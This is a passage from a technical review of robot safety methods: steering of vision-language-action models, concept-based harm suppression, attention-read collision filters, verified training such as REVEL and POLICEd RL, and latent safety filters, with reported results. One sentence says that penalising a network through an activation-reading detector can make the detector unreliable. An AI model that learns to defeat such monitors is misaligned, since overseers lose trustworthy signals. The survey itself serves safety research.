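The method is more useful for choices that are hard to express as a limit on movement. Buurmeijer and colleagues wanted a real robot arm to pick up a mug of coffee by its handle, because gripping the rim puts a finger in the coffee. The arm used the handle in 14% of runs without steering, 46% with a better instruction, 38% with Häon and colleagues' method and 74% with Buurmeijer and colleagues' method.

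In another test, the robot had to choose between a banana and a metal fork to put in a blender. It chose the banana in 52% of runs without steering and in all 50 runs with steering. It also chose a glass bowl over a plastic one to put in an oven in all 50 runs. Fifty successes in 50 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. The researchers trained the observers on 50 unsteered runs of the same tasks, so these results do not show that the method would recognise a different unsafe object.

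Buurmeijer and colleagues also found that stronger edits along an observer's direction generally shifted the planned movement further in the expected direction. This seems to conflict with MIND's tests on π₀.₅, where directions that predicted a movement pointed slightly against the ones that caused it. Buurmeijer and colleagues average over tokens, while MIND treats each token separately, which may partly explain the difference. An engineer needs to test each direction on the robot before relying on it.

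Other edits are meant to block harmful instructions. *SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) finds a direction in the activations for each of many concepts, such as "bowl", "knife" and "gasoline". A language model gives every concept a harm score between 0 and 1. While the robot runs, the method estimates how strongly each concept is present, multiplies this by the harm score, and adds up the results. If the total exceeds 0.85, it reduces the eight most harmful concepts by 60%.

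With this protection, OpenVLA followed 7.8% of harmful instructions, such as putting a can of gasoline on a lit stove, down from 84.7%. Its success on ordinary tasks fell only from 78.6% to 75.8%. However, a concept has the same harm score whatever the robot does with it. An instruction to move gasoline away from a heater involves the same concept, so reducing that concept could interfere with an action that makes the room safer.

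Wen and colleagues say the method does not cover unstable control, errors in perception or unexpected contact. It also covers only hazards that someone has put in the dictionary, although some of these concepts transfer between datasets. The method reduced the rate of harmful actions on one benchmark from 73.4% to 27.6% using concepts from another, compared with 10.9% using concepts from the same benchmark.

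### Using attention to find the robot's target

If a collision filter treats every object as an obstacle, a robot arm can't pick up a cup, so the filter needs a way to identify the object the arm is meant to touch. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) read this from π₀.₅'s attention without changing the activations.

In a transformer, attention determines how much each token draws on every other token. Each layer has several attention heads that do this separately. Each head's weights between the action tokens and the parts of the camera image show which parts most influence the action at that point.

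Park and colleagues ran the policy on four episodes and measured how much attention each head gave to the object that the robot should have been approaching. The best was head 3 in layer 12. Their method, KNOWS, then works as follows at each step:

1. A separate vision model finds the objects in the camera image. KNOWS represents each one as an ellipsoid, and does the same for the robot's gripper.
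2. It adds up the head's attention on each object over recent frames and divides by the object's size in the image, so that large objects have no advantage.
3. If one object has a clear lead, it is the target. If none does, every object counts as an obstacle.
4. A barrier-function filter keeps the gripper away from the obstacles.

For each obstacle, the barrier function is approximately the gap between the two ellipsoids:

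h = n · (p − q) − r_g − r_o

The gripper is centred at p and the obstacle at q, and n is a unit vector pointing from the obstacle towards the gripper. Their ellipsoids extend r_g and r_o from their centres along n. If the centres are 20 cm apart and the ellipsoids extend 8 cm and 5 cm, then h is 7 cm. With α = 0.1, the filter would let the gripper close this gap by at most 0.7 cm in one step.

Reading the head takes 0.8 milliseconds, because the policy has already done most of the computation. The whole filter takes 49 milliseconds, just under the 50 available at 20 steps per second. Most of that time is spent finding the objects and solving for the safe action.

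Park and colleagues compared KNOWS with a filter modelled on AEGIS, an earlier filter for VLAs that is unrelated to Shi and colleagues' shield of the same name. The comparison filter gets the obstacle's true position from the simulator at the start of each run and never updates it. The table shows the percentage of runs with a collision.

| Tasks | Obstacle | No filter | Position fixed at start | KNOWS |
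|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Still, in the robot's path | 88.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 |
| Object | Still, in the robot's path | 72.0 | 11.0 | 17.5 |
| Goal | Still, in the robot's path | 64.5 | 36.0 | 41.0 |
| Long | Still, in the robot's path | 83.5 | 14.0 | 39.5 |
| Spatial | Moving | 84.5 | 62.0 | 29.0 |
| Object | Moving | 48.5 | 50.0 | 14.0 |
| Goal | Moving | 90.0 | 90.5 | 30.5 |
| Long | Moving | 82.0 | 80.5 | 34.0 |

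With moving obstacles, KNOWS had far fewer collisions than the comparison filter on every group of tasks. But KNOWS updates the positions of objects and reads the target from the policy, while the comparison filter does neither. A filter with outdated positions will miss an obstacle that has moved. Measuring what the attention head contributes would have required a filter that updates the positions but gets the target from somewhere else, such as the written instruction.

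Updating positions matters much less when the obstacle stays still. In those tests, KNOWS had more collisions than the comparison filter on three of the four groups in the table, and on all four when the obstacle was next to the target. Some of these differences are small, and the comparison filter had perfect information from the simulator. But each percentage comes from about 200 runs, so the difference on the Long tasks is too large to dismiss as chance. Park and colleagues chose the head using Spatial tasks, whereas the Long tasks have several stages, so the head may be less reliable at following a target that keeps changing.

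The head shows which object the policy is approaching, but not whether the robot should touch it. Suppose someone asks for a cup and the policy reaches for a phone by mistake. The head would correctly identify the phone as the policy's target, and the filter would stop protecting it. The researchers supplied the rule that everything except the target is an obstacle, as well as the ellipsoids and the barrier function.

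The reading also seems to be worse in runs that fail. In 80 Long episodes, the head's early attention on the correct object predicted success with an AUROC of 0.89. Attention on the object's destination, which was not yet relevant, had an AUROC of only 0.55. Low attention on the correct object could be a useful warning, but it also means the filter is more likely to have the wrong target, or none, when the policy is about to fail.

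### What each method guarantees

Each of these methods guarantees something by construction, but the guarantee usually applies to the network's activations rather than to the machine.

| Method | What defines danger | What holds by construction |
|---|---|---|
| LAE | Recorded collisions | The policy is unchanged until the classifier flags three steps in a row |
| CLAE | A reward and the camera positions | Each edit stays within fixed bounds |
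| Häon and colleagues | Words an engineer chooses | The chosen neurons keep a set value |
| Buurmeijer and colleagues | Limits or labels an engineer chooses | The observer's estimate stays within its limits |
| SAFE-Dict | Harm scores from a language model | Harmful concepts shrink by a fixed share when the total is too high |
| KNOWS | Contact with anything except the target | The chosen action meets the filter's approximate gap condition, or the arm stops |

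The barrier argument does not apply directly to an activation edit, because the policy's later layers still determine the action. A proof would have to cover those layers, the edit and the machine's dynamics together.

KNOWS chooses the final action, so it comes closest to a guarantee, but Park and colleagues call its barrier function a practical safety margin, not a formal certificate. The margin holds only if the vision model finds every object and gives it a large enough ellipsoid, the head identifies the right target, and the robot's lower-level controller carries out the commands accurately. The filter protects only the gripper, and the elbow and upper arm sometimes hit things. Its constraint accounts for the gripper's motion during the next step but not the obstacle's. If no action satisfies the constraint, the arm stops, which may not help when an obstacle is moving towards it.

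A proof might be more feasible for the drones, because the networks that LAE adds are about the size of the controllers that verification tools can already handle. But the proof would also have to cover the drone policy itself, the recurrent network's memory, and up to seven other drones that react to one another.

A more practical option is to put a conventional filter after the edited policy, as Buurmeijer and colleagues suggest. Any guarantee would then come from the filter. The edit could still help if it made the policy propose fewer unsafe actions, because the filter would interrupt the task less often. The edit could also handle preferences that the filter has no formula for, such as holding a coffee mug by its handle.

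## Can constraints be built into the training loop?

A proof about a policy's weights covers only those weights, and training changes them with every update. Running a verifier after each update would work if verifiers were fast enough. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) found in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* that the best tools of the time could not verify any of their networks within half an hour. Even at half an hour per check, 1,000 updates would take about three weeks. Verifiers are now much faster on small controllers, but a training run can involve many thousands of updates.

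Researchers have therefore looked for something smaller to check, such as the action the network proposes, the range its weights may take, its last layer, or its behaviour in a narrow zone near the failure states. Some of these methods protect the machine while it learns, but others allow accidents during training and guarantee safety only for the finished policy.

### A verified program that improves with the network

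Anderson and colleagues' method, REVEL, verifies a small program instead of the network. As with Zhu and colleagues' shield, the program takes over whenever the network's action might move the system outside the program's invariant. Zhu and colleagues created their shield after training, but REVEL uses one from the start and improves it as the network learns.

A program that never improves can limit what the network learns. Suppose the cart's program always brakes at 2 m/s². From 10 m/s it needs 25 m to stop, so its invariant excludes every smaller gap at that speed. The program takes over at 25 m, even though the cart's brakes could stop it in 10 m, and the network never explores later braking. A program that brakes at 4 m/s² needs only 12.5 m, so the network can explore gaps down to that distance.

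REVEL starts with a safe program written by an engineer and repeats three steps:

1. Lift the program into a network, by training the network to imitate it. The combined system is safe because its safety depends only on the program and the invariant.
2. Improve the network with ordinary reinforcement learning. The program still overrules any action that might leave the invariant, so even a bad update cannot make the system unsafe.
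3. Project the result back to a program. REVEL fits a new program to the combined behaviour of the network and the old program, proves the new one safe, and computes its invariant.

The last step, policy extraction, is repeated throughout training. It is the hardest step because the new program has to resemble the network and be provably safe. REVEL's programs divide the state space into regions and use one linear formula in each. To make a program more flexible, the algorithm splits a region in two and fits a formula to each half. Before each small change to a formula, it finds a box of similar formulas and proves that they are all safe. If the changed formula would fall outside the box, the algorithm uses the nearest one inside it. It therefore has to verify only the formulas near the path that the fitting takes.

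Each new cycle begins with a copy of the program, so it discards anything the network learned that the program cannot express. Interventions also slow learning. When the program takes over, the action does not depend on the network, so that step gives the network little useful information. Anderson and colleagues prove that over T cycles, the average cost of the programs exceeds the cost of the best program by an amount of order

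σ√(1/T + e) + β + Lζ.

Here σ is the noise in the estimated gradients, e is the error in the projection step, β is the bias from sampling, L measures how sharply the gradient changes between policies, and ζ limits how often the program takes over. Running more cycles shrinks only the 1/T term, so frequent interventions weaken the bound however long training continues. The proof also assumes the cost is a convex function of the policy, which is unlikely to be true for most robot tasks.

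The researchers tested REVEL on ten simulated control tasks. They compared it with DDPG, a standard learning algorithm to which they added a penalty for violations, and with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which limits expected violations. DDPG and CPO each broke the safety rule during training on eight tasks. REVEL's proof rules out violations as long as its model of the dynamics is correct. The table shows the average number of violations per run and the time REVEL spent on its network and its program.

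| Task | Violations with DDPG | Violations with CPO | REVEL: network updates | REVEL: program updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 | 1,292 s | 113 s |
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 1,097 s | 56 s |
| Mountain car | 0 | 3.6 | 1,900 s | 5,315 s |
| Car racing | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 4,361 s | 15,892 s |
| Noisy road, 2D | 107.4 | 0 | 935 s | 25,514 s |

Safety did not usually make the final policy worse. REVEL performed about as well as DDPG or better on seven tasks. Improving the program worked better than keeping the original on four tasks, and much better on two of them. In the cruise control task, a car has to follow another as closely as possible. In the runs that Anderson and colleagues plotted, the DDPG and CPO policies hit the car in front. The policy with a fixed program slowed early, while REVEL's closed the gap faster and braked later without crashing.

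The main drawback is computing time. On the pendulum and cruise control tasks, the safety rules were simple and the program updates were quick. On the other eight tasks, updating the program took an average of 87% of REVEL's time. On the two-dimensional noisy road, program updates took seven hours, compared with 16 minutes for network updates.

An engineer also has to supply a worst-case model of the dynamics, which REVEL uses to verify the program and to check each action. Anderson and colleagues built these models by hand from linear pieces and kept them fixed during training.

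### Limiting the weights to a safe range

REVEL's proof covers the network only while the program can override it. *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) proves that every network in a whole range is safe without a backup.

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight, usually a bell curve, instead of a single number, and draws its weights at random from these distributions. Drawing new weights at every step makes the network behave slightly differently each time, which is a natural way to explore. But a bell curve has no outer limit, so the network will occasionally draw extreme weights that cause a dangerous action. Lechner and colleagues prevent this by accepting a weight only if it is within a distance ε of its mean. They call the permitted combinations a safe weight set if no sequence of draws from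 it can lead to a failure.

Suppose the cart brakes at w times its speed, and w has a mean of 0.5. From speed v, it travels a total of v/w metres, so from 8 m/s it needs 16 m. With ε = 0.1, w can be as low as 0.4, and the cart might need 20 m. If the gap is at least 2.5 times the speed, the cart is safe for every permitted w, even if w changes at each step. With ε = 0.5, w can be zero, so the cart might never brake and no gap is large enough.

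For a real network, Lechner and colleagues train a second, ordinary network to mark out the invariant. Its output should be non-negative inside the invariant and negative outside. A solver then checks three conditions:

- Every starting state is inside the invariant.
- No failure state is inside it.
- From every state inside it, every permitted choice of weights leads to another state inside it.

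The last condition must hold for all states and all permitted weights, so the solver limits each neuron's input to the range that those weights could produce. This encoding is exact for the policy network, so it adds no impossible outputs. If the solver finds a counterexample, the researchers add it to the training data, retrain the second network and check again. When all three conditions hold, the system is safe forever, whereas many proofs about neural controllers cover only a few seconds.

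They tested the method on three small systems, with two policies for each. One policy had all its weights drawn at random, and the other had fixed weights in its first layer. The search for an invariant succeeded for only one of the six policies without retraining on counterexamples, but for all six with retraining and extra examples labelled by simulation. The largest ε they could verify ranged from 0.5 to 2 standard deviations, and the search took 40 seconds to 15 minutes.

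For the pendulum policy that drew all 65 of its weights at random, the proof covered only draws with every weight within 1.5 standard deviations of its mean. If the weights vary independently, only about one unrestricted draw in 11,000 meets these limits. The proof therefore gives almost no assurance about the original Bayesian network, and it holds only if the policy applies the limits whenever it runs.

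Lechner and colleagues also outline how to use safe weight sets during learning:

1. Find a safe ε for the current policy.
2. Explore using only weights within ε of their means.
3. Use the results to update the means, but move each mean by no more than ε.
4. Repeat from the new means.

The updated policy is safe if it uses exactly the new means, because they are inside the set the solver has already checked. But exploring again requires another proof, because a range around the new means extends beyond that set. At 15 minutes each, the proofs for 1,000 updates would take about ten days. Reusing the previous invariant as a starting point might make this faster, but the researchers did not test the learning procedure. Their experiments covered only systems with two or three state variables and policies with a single hidden layer of 16 neurons.

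### Correcting the last layer

A policy built from ReLU units uses one linear formula in each region of the state space. *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (Sun and Shoukry, 2021) first works out which formulas are safe in each part of the space, then adjusts the network so that it uses only those.

Most of the work can happen before training. The method divides the state space into cells and the possible linear formulas into groups. For each combination of cell and group, it computes a set that contains every state the machine could reach in one step. It then works backwards from the obstacles, marking a cell as unsafe if every group of formulas might lead from it to an obstacle or to another unsafe cell. When this process finds no more unsafe cells, each remaining cell has at least one group of formulas that keeps the machine among the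 safe cells forever.

Next, they train a small network for each safe cell and correct it so that all its formulas belong to a safe group. Changing the weights in the early layers would also move the boundaries between regions, which would make the correction hard to compute. They therefore change only the output layer, which computes

u = W h(x) + b,

where h(x) contains the outputs of the last hidden layer. The boundaries depend on when the hidden units switch on and off. Changing W and b leaves those boundaries in place and changes only the formulas.

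For example, the cart's two-unit policy combines ReLU(2v − g) and ReLU(2v − g − 5), and it coasts when both units are off. In the cell where the gap is 42 to 44 m and the speed is 19.5 to 20 m/s, both units are always off, so the output is just the offset b, which is zero. If the safe formulas for this cell all brake at 4 m/s² or more, the correction raises b to 4, and the units still switch at g = 2v and g = 2v − 5. The correction cannot make the cart brake harder at the 42 m end of the cell, because both units are off there too. Each cell has its own network, so the new offset does not affect the cart elsewhere.

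Many corrections may satisfy the safety condition, so the algorithm looks for one that changes the policy's actions as little as possible. It does this by minimising an upper limit on the largest change anywhere in the cell. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. Training also favours actions from the safe group, so the correction is usually small.

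Sun and Shoukry tested their method on a simulated wheeled robot with three state variables: two position coordinates and a heading. For one layout of obstacles, they used 552 cells and 160 groups of formulas. The calculations before training took just over two minutes, and training took about eight. The finished policy avoided every obstacle, as the proof requires. They also used ordinary imitation learning to train much larger networks on the same data, but found starting states from which each of those networks steered the robot into an obstacle.

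They also trained a policy for a small robotic car, allowing for limited error in the model of its motion. The car completed several laps of a track without breaking the safety rule. However, the proof does not guarantee that a robot will reach its goal, which still depends on how well the training went and must be checked separately.

Sun and Shoukry's algorithm can alternate between training and correcting the weights, but in the simulations they corrected the weights only once, at the end. The results therefore show how to obtain a safe finished policy, but not how to keep a robot safe while it learns.

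The method needs much more computation as the number of state variables grows. In a test on simple linear systems, going from two variables to ten increased the number of cells from 69 to 17,664, and building the graph of possible movements between them took 2.7 hours. This division was coarse, since each extra variable only doubled the number of cells. Dividing each of ten variables into ten intervals would produce 10 billion cells.

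### Keeping the policy simple near danger

An engineer may not need to understand the whole policy if the machine has to cross a particular zone before it can fail. *POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) forces the network to use a single linear formula in that zone, but lets the policy be as complicated as training makes it elsewhere.

The method applies to a limit on a weighted sum of the state variables, such as a maximum speed. Write this sum as y and the limit as y ≤ d. The buffer zone contains the states where y is between d − r and d. If y never increases inside this zone, the machine cannot cross it.

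The researchers make the policy linear there with an earlier algorithm called POLICE, which adds an offset to each layer so that no unit switches on or off inside the buffer. In the cart's policy, for example, changing a unit from ReLU(2v − g) to ReLU(2v − g + 3) moves its switching line from g = 2v to g = 2v + 3. The network trains as usual with these offsets, and the finished policy needs no extra computation while it runs.

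The safety condition then has to hold only at the corners of the buffer. A linear function reaches its highest value over such a region at a corner, so checking the corners covers everything between them. Real dynamics are rarely linear, so Bouvier and colleagues include a margin. Let ε be the largest difference, anywhere in the buffer, between the true rate of change of y and a linear approximation of it. Their condition is that at every corner,

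rate of change of y ≤ −2ε.

At the corners, the linear approximation differs from the true rate by at most ε, so the approximation is at most −ε there. Because the policy and the approximation are both linear, the approximation is at most −ε throughout the buffer. The true rate is at most ε higher than the approximation, so it is never above zero in the buffer.

A machine that moves in steps could jump over a narrow buffer, so the buffer must be at least as wide as the largest possible increase in y in one step. In one example, a point moves in a square at up to 1 unit per second in each direction, with steps of 0.1 seconds. A wall blocks upward movement at a height of 0.7, so the buffer runs from 0.6 to 0.7. Checking the four corners of this rectangle is enough. The number of corners doubles with each added state variable, so a box in 20 dimensions has more than a million.

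The engineer does not need equations for the dynamics, only a simulator to measure the rate of change at each corner and random samples to estimate ε. But the guarantee holds only if the estimate is at least as large as the true value. Samples can miss the most nonlinear part of the buffer, so the estimate can be too small even when the rest of the proof is correct. A very large ε would be safer, but it makes the condition at the corners harder to satisfy.

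The condition also has to hold when training ends, which the learning algorithm may not achieve. During training, the policy can still break the limit. Bouvier and colleagues report that in simulations with a seven-joint robot arm, their method respected the limit better and earned more reward than all the methods they compared it with.

A more serious restriction is that the action must immediately affect the rate of change of y. A speed limit for the cart meets this condition because braking directly reduces the speed, but the distance to the wall does not, because the cart keeps moving towards the wall for a while however hard it brakes. The distance failed as a barrier function for the same reason.

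One solution is to choose a stricter limit that includes the speed. For a cart with a top speed of 20 m/s, requiring the gap in metres to be at least four times the speed in m/s would work. Near that limit, the cart could brake at a rate in m/s² equal to a quarter of its speed, which never exceeds the available 5 m/s². But at 10 m/s, the cart would have to stay 40 m from the wall, even though it needs only 10 m to stop. The required gap is too large because the limit has to be a straight line in gap and speed, whereas the true stopping distance is a curve.

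In a later paper, *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (2024), Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr extend the method to limits on quantities that actions affect only after a delay. They use the linear zone to slow the machine before it reaches the limit. They prove that the resulting policies are safe when the dynamics contain no randomness, and demonstrate them on a pendulum and a simulated space shuttle landing.

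POLICEd RL is unusual because it makes the policy simple enough near the safety limit for an engineer to write it as one formula and check it. Most of the policy can remain opaque. This works well when someone can describe the danger as a simple limit on known variables. It would not help a camera-driven robot avoid a cup, because no simple combination of pixel values measures the distance to the cup.

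### Using safety information without a proof

When reachability analysis fails to prove a policy safe, it still identifies the starting states from which the policy might leave the safe set, and an engineer can use them to retrain it. For three neural controllers, this kind of retraining reduced the volume of such starting states by 84.6%, 54.4% and 30.9%.

These reductions don't measure how many fewer crashes there would be, because some of the original states may have been safe all along. Retraining could reduce the volume by improving the controller's actions, which prevents accidents, or by making its behaviour easier to bound, which is useful but doesn't prevent them. All three controllers still had some starting states that the analysis could not rule out.

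Another option is to give the policy safety information and let training determine how the policy uses it. Mani and colleagues (2025) add a learned safety representation to the policy's input. For the cart, a similar input would be the spare stopping distance, g − v²/10, provided along with the gap and speed. The policy could then learn to brake when this distance is small, without having to learn how the gap and speed combine. But nothing forces the policy to use the extra input, so adding it does not constrain the policy's actions.

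The reward could also include the safety reading, but evidence from language models shows that penalising a network using a detector that reads its activations can make the detector unreliable.

REVEL and POLICEd RL avoid this problem because their guarantees do not depend on a learned detector of the network's activations. Huang and colleagues' failure detector, ActProbe, had a more limited role in training because it only ended practice runs early and did not penalize the policy based on its score. The final success rate came from the task itself, so it would have shown whether the detector was stopping the wrong runs.

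### Larger robots and weaker guarantees

The methods that provide proofs during or after training mostly apply to machines with a few state variables. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) focuses on small networks. The goal is a policy that earns as much reward as possible while meeting every safety constraint at every step, in any situation the robot could encounter.

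*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts a weaker guarantee in order to train policies for humanoid and flying robots. It extends RSGF-RL, an algorithm that earlier studies had tested only in fairly simple simulations. With high probability, the algorithm keeps the policy within its constraints throughout learning. It also converges to a critical point, where the gradient offers no further improvement within the constraints.

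The constraints apply to whole runs and can limit either the total penalty for unsafe behavior or the probability of a violation. If an engineer allows a humanoid to fall in at most 1% of runs, it could still fall about 100 times in 10,000 practice runs, even if it meets this constraint throughout training. That may be acceptable for a robot on a padded floor, but not for one working near people.

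These robots learned in simulation and then used their policies in the real world without further training. Falls in simulation did no damage, so the main concern was how well the finished policy transferred. A limit on violations in the simulator applies to the real robot only if the simulator is accurate enough. The guarantee during learning would matter more for a robot that keeps training after deployment, because its mistakes would all happen on the real machine.

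## How far do safety mechanisms get without reading the policy?

A filter based on the cart's stopping distance prevents a crash whether a neural network, a person or a random number generator proposes the actions. If engineers could build such a filter for every robot, they wouldn't need to find out what a policy has learned, and they could replace or retrain it without repeating the safety work. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, add that even a policy with good safety training can propose a dangerous action in an unfamiliar situation. Only a separate mechanism can keep that action from reaching the motors.

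This is a serious objection to reading activations, since most methods for doing so provide no guarantees about the machine. But the cart's filter works because someone can write down the stopping distance. A robot arm in a kitchen needs equivalent information from another source.

### A barrier function around a VLA

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, get it from cameras. Their filter, AEGIS, is the one on which Park and colleagues modelled the comparison filter in their tests of KNOWS. It works as follows:

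1. A separate vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image, and names the one object most likely to be in the robot's way, such as a red milk carton.
2. An object detector finds that object in the image, and depth measurements from two viewpoints turn it into a cloud of points in space.
3. The software discards stray points and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the rest. Another ellipsoid, of fixed size, encloses the gripper.
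4. As in KNOWS, a barrier-function filter limits how quickly the gap between the two ellipsoids can close.

The last step takes 0.36 milliseconds, less than 2% of the control cycle.

To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues created SafeLIBERO, which adds everyday objects to 16 LIBERO tasks as obstacles. Some obstacles are beside the target, and others are in the robot's path. The table shows results for π₀.₅ over 1,600 episodes.

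| | π₀.₅ alone | With AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| No collision, gripper moves without turning | 18.7% | 77.9% |
| No collision, gripper moves and turns | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Task completed, gripper moves without turning | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| Task completed, gripper moves and turns | 57.8% | 67.5% |

Task success rose partly because the unfiltered robot often knocked over an obstacle that then hid the target. On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3% when the gripper could also turn, possibly because avoiding an obstacle can move the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training data, such as unusually high ones. Hu and colleagues observed that the policy sometimes behaved erratically there and never returned to the task.

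AEGIS proves that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle, yet between a fifth and a third of the filtered runs still had a collision. The proof assumes that the system has identified the right obstacle and that both ellipsoids fully enclose their objects. The vision-language model may name the wrong object, or the detector may get the obstacle's position wrong. AEGIS also discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, which removes bad measurements but could cut off the neck of a bottle. The proof covers only the gripper, so the elbow can still hit something.

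AEGIS therefore removes the need to interpret the policy, but the robot's safety now depends on two other neural networks that nobody has interpreted either. Their errors are easier to check, because an engineer can compare the named object and its ellipsoid with the real scene.

### Learning which situations are doomed

A distance between ellipsoids is no help in preventing spills. For hazards like this, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, train a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers z and predicts how z will change after each action. People label recorded images as failures or not, and a classifier ℓ learns to give failures a negative score. The researchers then train a value function to satisfy

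V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)},

where z′ is the predicted next state and the maximum is over the available actions. V is the worst score that the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. So and colleagues' barrier function also records the worst future moment, but under one particular policy.

At run time, the world model predicts the result of the proposed action. If V is high enough for that result, the action goes ahead. Otherwise a safety policy, trained to keep V high, takes over. All of this training happens inside the world model's predictions, so the robot doesn't have to cause further accidents while the filter learns.

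The first test was a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer around an obstacle, a problem simple enough to compute the true safe set. The safety policy, using images and the car's heading, avoided a collision from 240 of 250 states where one was avoidable. A version trained with the exact state and dynamics managed 246. The image-based filter made fewer dangerous errors, marking 0.3% of all states as safe when a collision was unavoidable, compared with 1.1% for the exact-state version. But it wrongly marked 2.1% as unsafe, compared with 0.8%.

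The researchers then removed right turns from the world model's training data. The filter now classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision. It erred on the side of caution because the missing data covered a way to escape. The next experiment showed that missing data about a hazard can have the opposite effect.

Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on a real robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which sweets spilled. They deliberately trained a bad policy that lifted the bag by its closed end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs on its own and in 4 of 15 with the filter, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. The filter didn't interfere with a competent policy. It also stopped a human operator from tipping out the bag, whereas a method that reads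 one policy's activations could not be applied to a person.

The filter still worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed to prevent spills with plain and peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. The researchers suggest that the images looked similar enough to the training images, but that the world model had not learned how these bags move. As with the cart's worn brakes, the model predicts the motion wrongly, but here no one can correct it by changing a number in a formula. The researchers also acknowledge that their filter has no formal guarantee, since the world model, the classifier and the value function can each be wrong.

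This approach only partly avoids interpretability, because the classifier ℓ is a probe, trained on the activations of a world model instead of a policy. The world model is more useful for a filter because it predicts the results of many actions, including ones the policy would never choose.

### Constraints written in words

Each new constraint requires a new value function, which is impractical for a household robot whose owner keeps changing the rules. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) therefore trains one filter that takes the constraint as text, such as "avoid the milk box". Its input is the average of the activations that π₀.₅'s vision-language part computes from the images, the text and the robot's position. A simpler controller proposes the actions, so the filter uses one policy's activations to supervise another.

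In a simulated task of placing a block while avoiding named objects, the filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 76% to 46%, but the success rate also fell, from 100% to 40%. When wiping a table, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, while the share of dirt removed dropped from 62% to 6%. The filter was more useful when the robot had to stack three blocks in a set order. Without the filter, the controller always reached for the wrong block first. With it, the robot picked up no block out of order in 80% of runs and completed the stack in 52%.

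Poor vision explains only some of these failures. A version of the filter that received the exact positions of all the objects still had collisions in 46% of block-placing runs, although it completed 60% of them. Tabbara and colleagues suspect that averaging the activations discards details of where things are. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues criticised the same averaging step in earlier work on sparse autoencoders.

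Another test checked whether the filter responds to the words or just avoids everything. With familiar objects, the robot touched the forbidden one in 26% of runs and a permitted one in 74%. With unfamiliar objects, the figures were 52% and 60%, so the filter barely distinguished forbidden objects from permitted ones.

During training, the simulator measured how close the robot came to each forbidden object. Outside a simulator, something else has to detect broken constraints, and vision-language models are an obvious candidate. Tabbara and colleagues tested 11 of them on single moments from robot recordings. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95.2% of the safe moments but only 56.4% of the failures. Newer models may do better.

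### Where to put the filter during training

A filter can also protect a robot while it learns, usually by action projection, which replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) compares two ways to do this. The filter can be part of the environment, so the learner proposes an action and experiences only the result of the corrected one. Or it can be the policy's last layer, so training also accounts for how the filter changes each proposal.

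Both have a problem called action aliasing. Suppose the cart must brake at 4 m/s² or more to stay safe. The filter turns proposals of 0, 1 and 3 m/s² into the same action, so they all earn the same reward, and nothing indicates that 3 is better than 0. With the filter in the environment, an accurate critic gives all three the same value. With the filter in the policy, raising the proposal from 1 to 1.1 changes nothing, so training doesn't adjust the policy.

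The best achievable reward is the same in both cases, and for some algorithms that choose actions at random, so is every training update. The difference matters for algorithms whose policies always choose the same action in a given state. The usual remedy is to add a term to the policy's training, such as a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. The table shows average returns for one such algorithm, TD3. Values closer to zero are better. The last two columns use the best remedy and weight for each task.

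| Task | Filter in environment | Filter in policy | Environment, with penalty | Policy, with extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the environment is usually better. An imperfect critic may even help, because its errors can produce a nonzero gradient where an accurate critic's gradient would be zero. With a remedy, putting the filter in the policy often gives higher returns, but training takes roughly 3 to 12 times as long.

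The filter keeps the executed actions safe with or without a penalty during training, which can hide how little the policy has learned about safety. The quadrotor policy trained without a penalty averaged 194 corrections per test run, compared with 46 under the largest penalty. Removing the filter from such a policy after training could be dangerous. But a large penalty can make a policy too conservative. On the pendulum, it reduced corrections to zero but lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5.

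### Keeping each generated action within limits

VLAs such as π₀.₅ generate a planned sequence of actions by starting from random numbers and adjusting them over several steps. Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ActSafeGuard*, build a limit into each adjustment. If x is the current plan and d is the next adjustment, a limit of the form a · x ≤ b allows at most the fraction

s = min(1, (b − a · x)/(a · d))

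of an adjustment that moves towards it. With several limits, the smallest fraction applies. For example, suppose two joints are at 0.8 and 0.5 radians, the first must not exceed 1.0, and the adjustment would add 0.4 and 0.2. ActSafeGuard halves the whole adjustment, which gives 1.0 and 0.6. If the random starting numbers are within the limits, so is the finished plan.

Unlike Sun and Shoukry's correction of a network's last layer, this method doesn't change the weights while the robot runs. But the scaling is also active during training, so the policy can adapt to it. Once an adjustment reaches a limit, making it longer has no effect, but changing its direction still does. When training no longer took the scaling into account, success at placing a shoe fell from 98% to 3%, though on another task it fell only from 97% to 95%.

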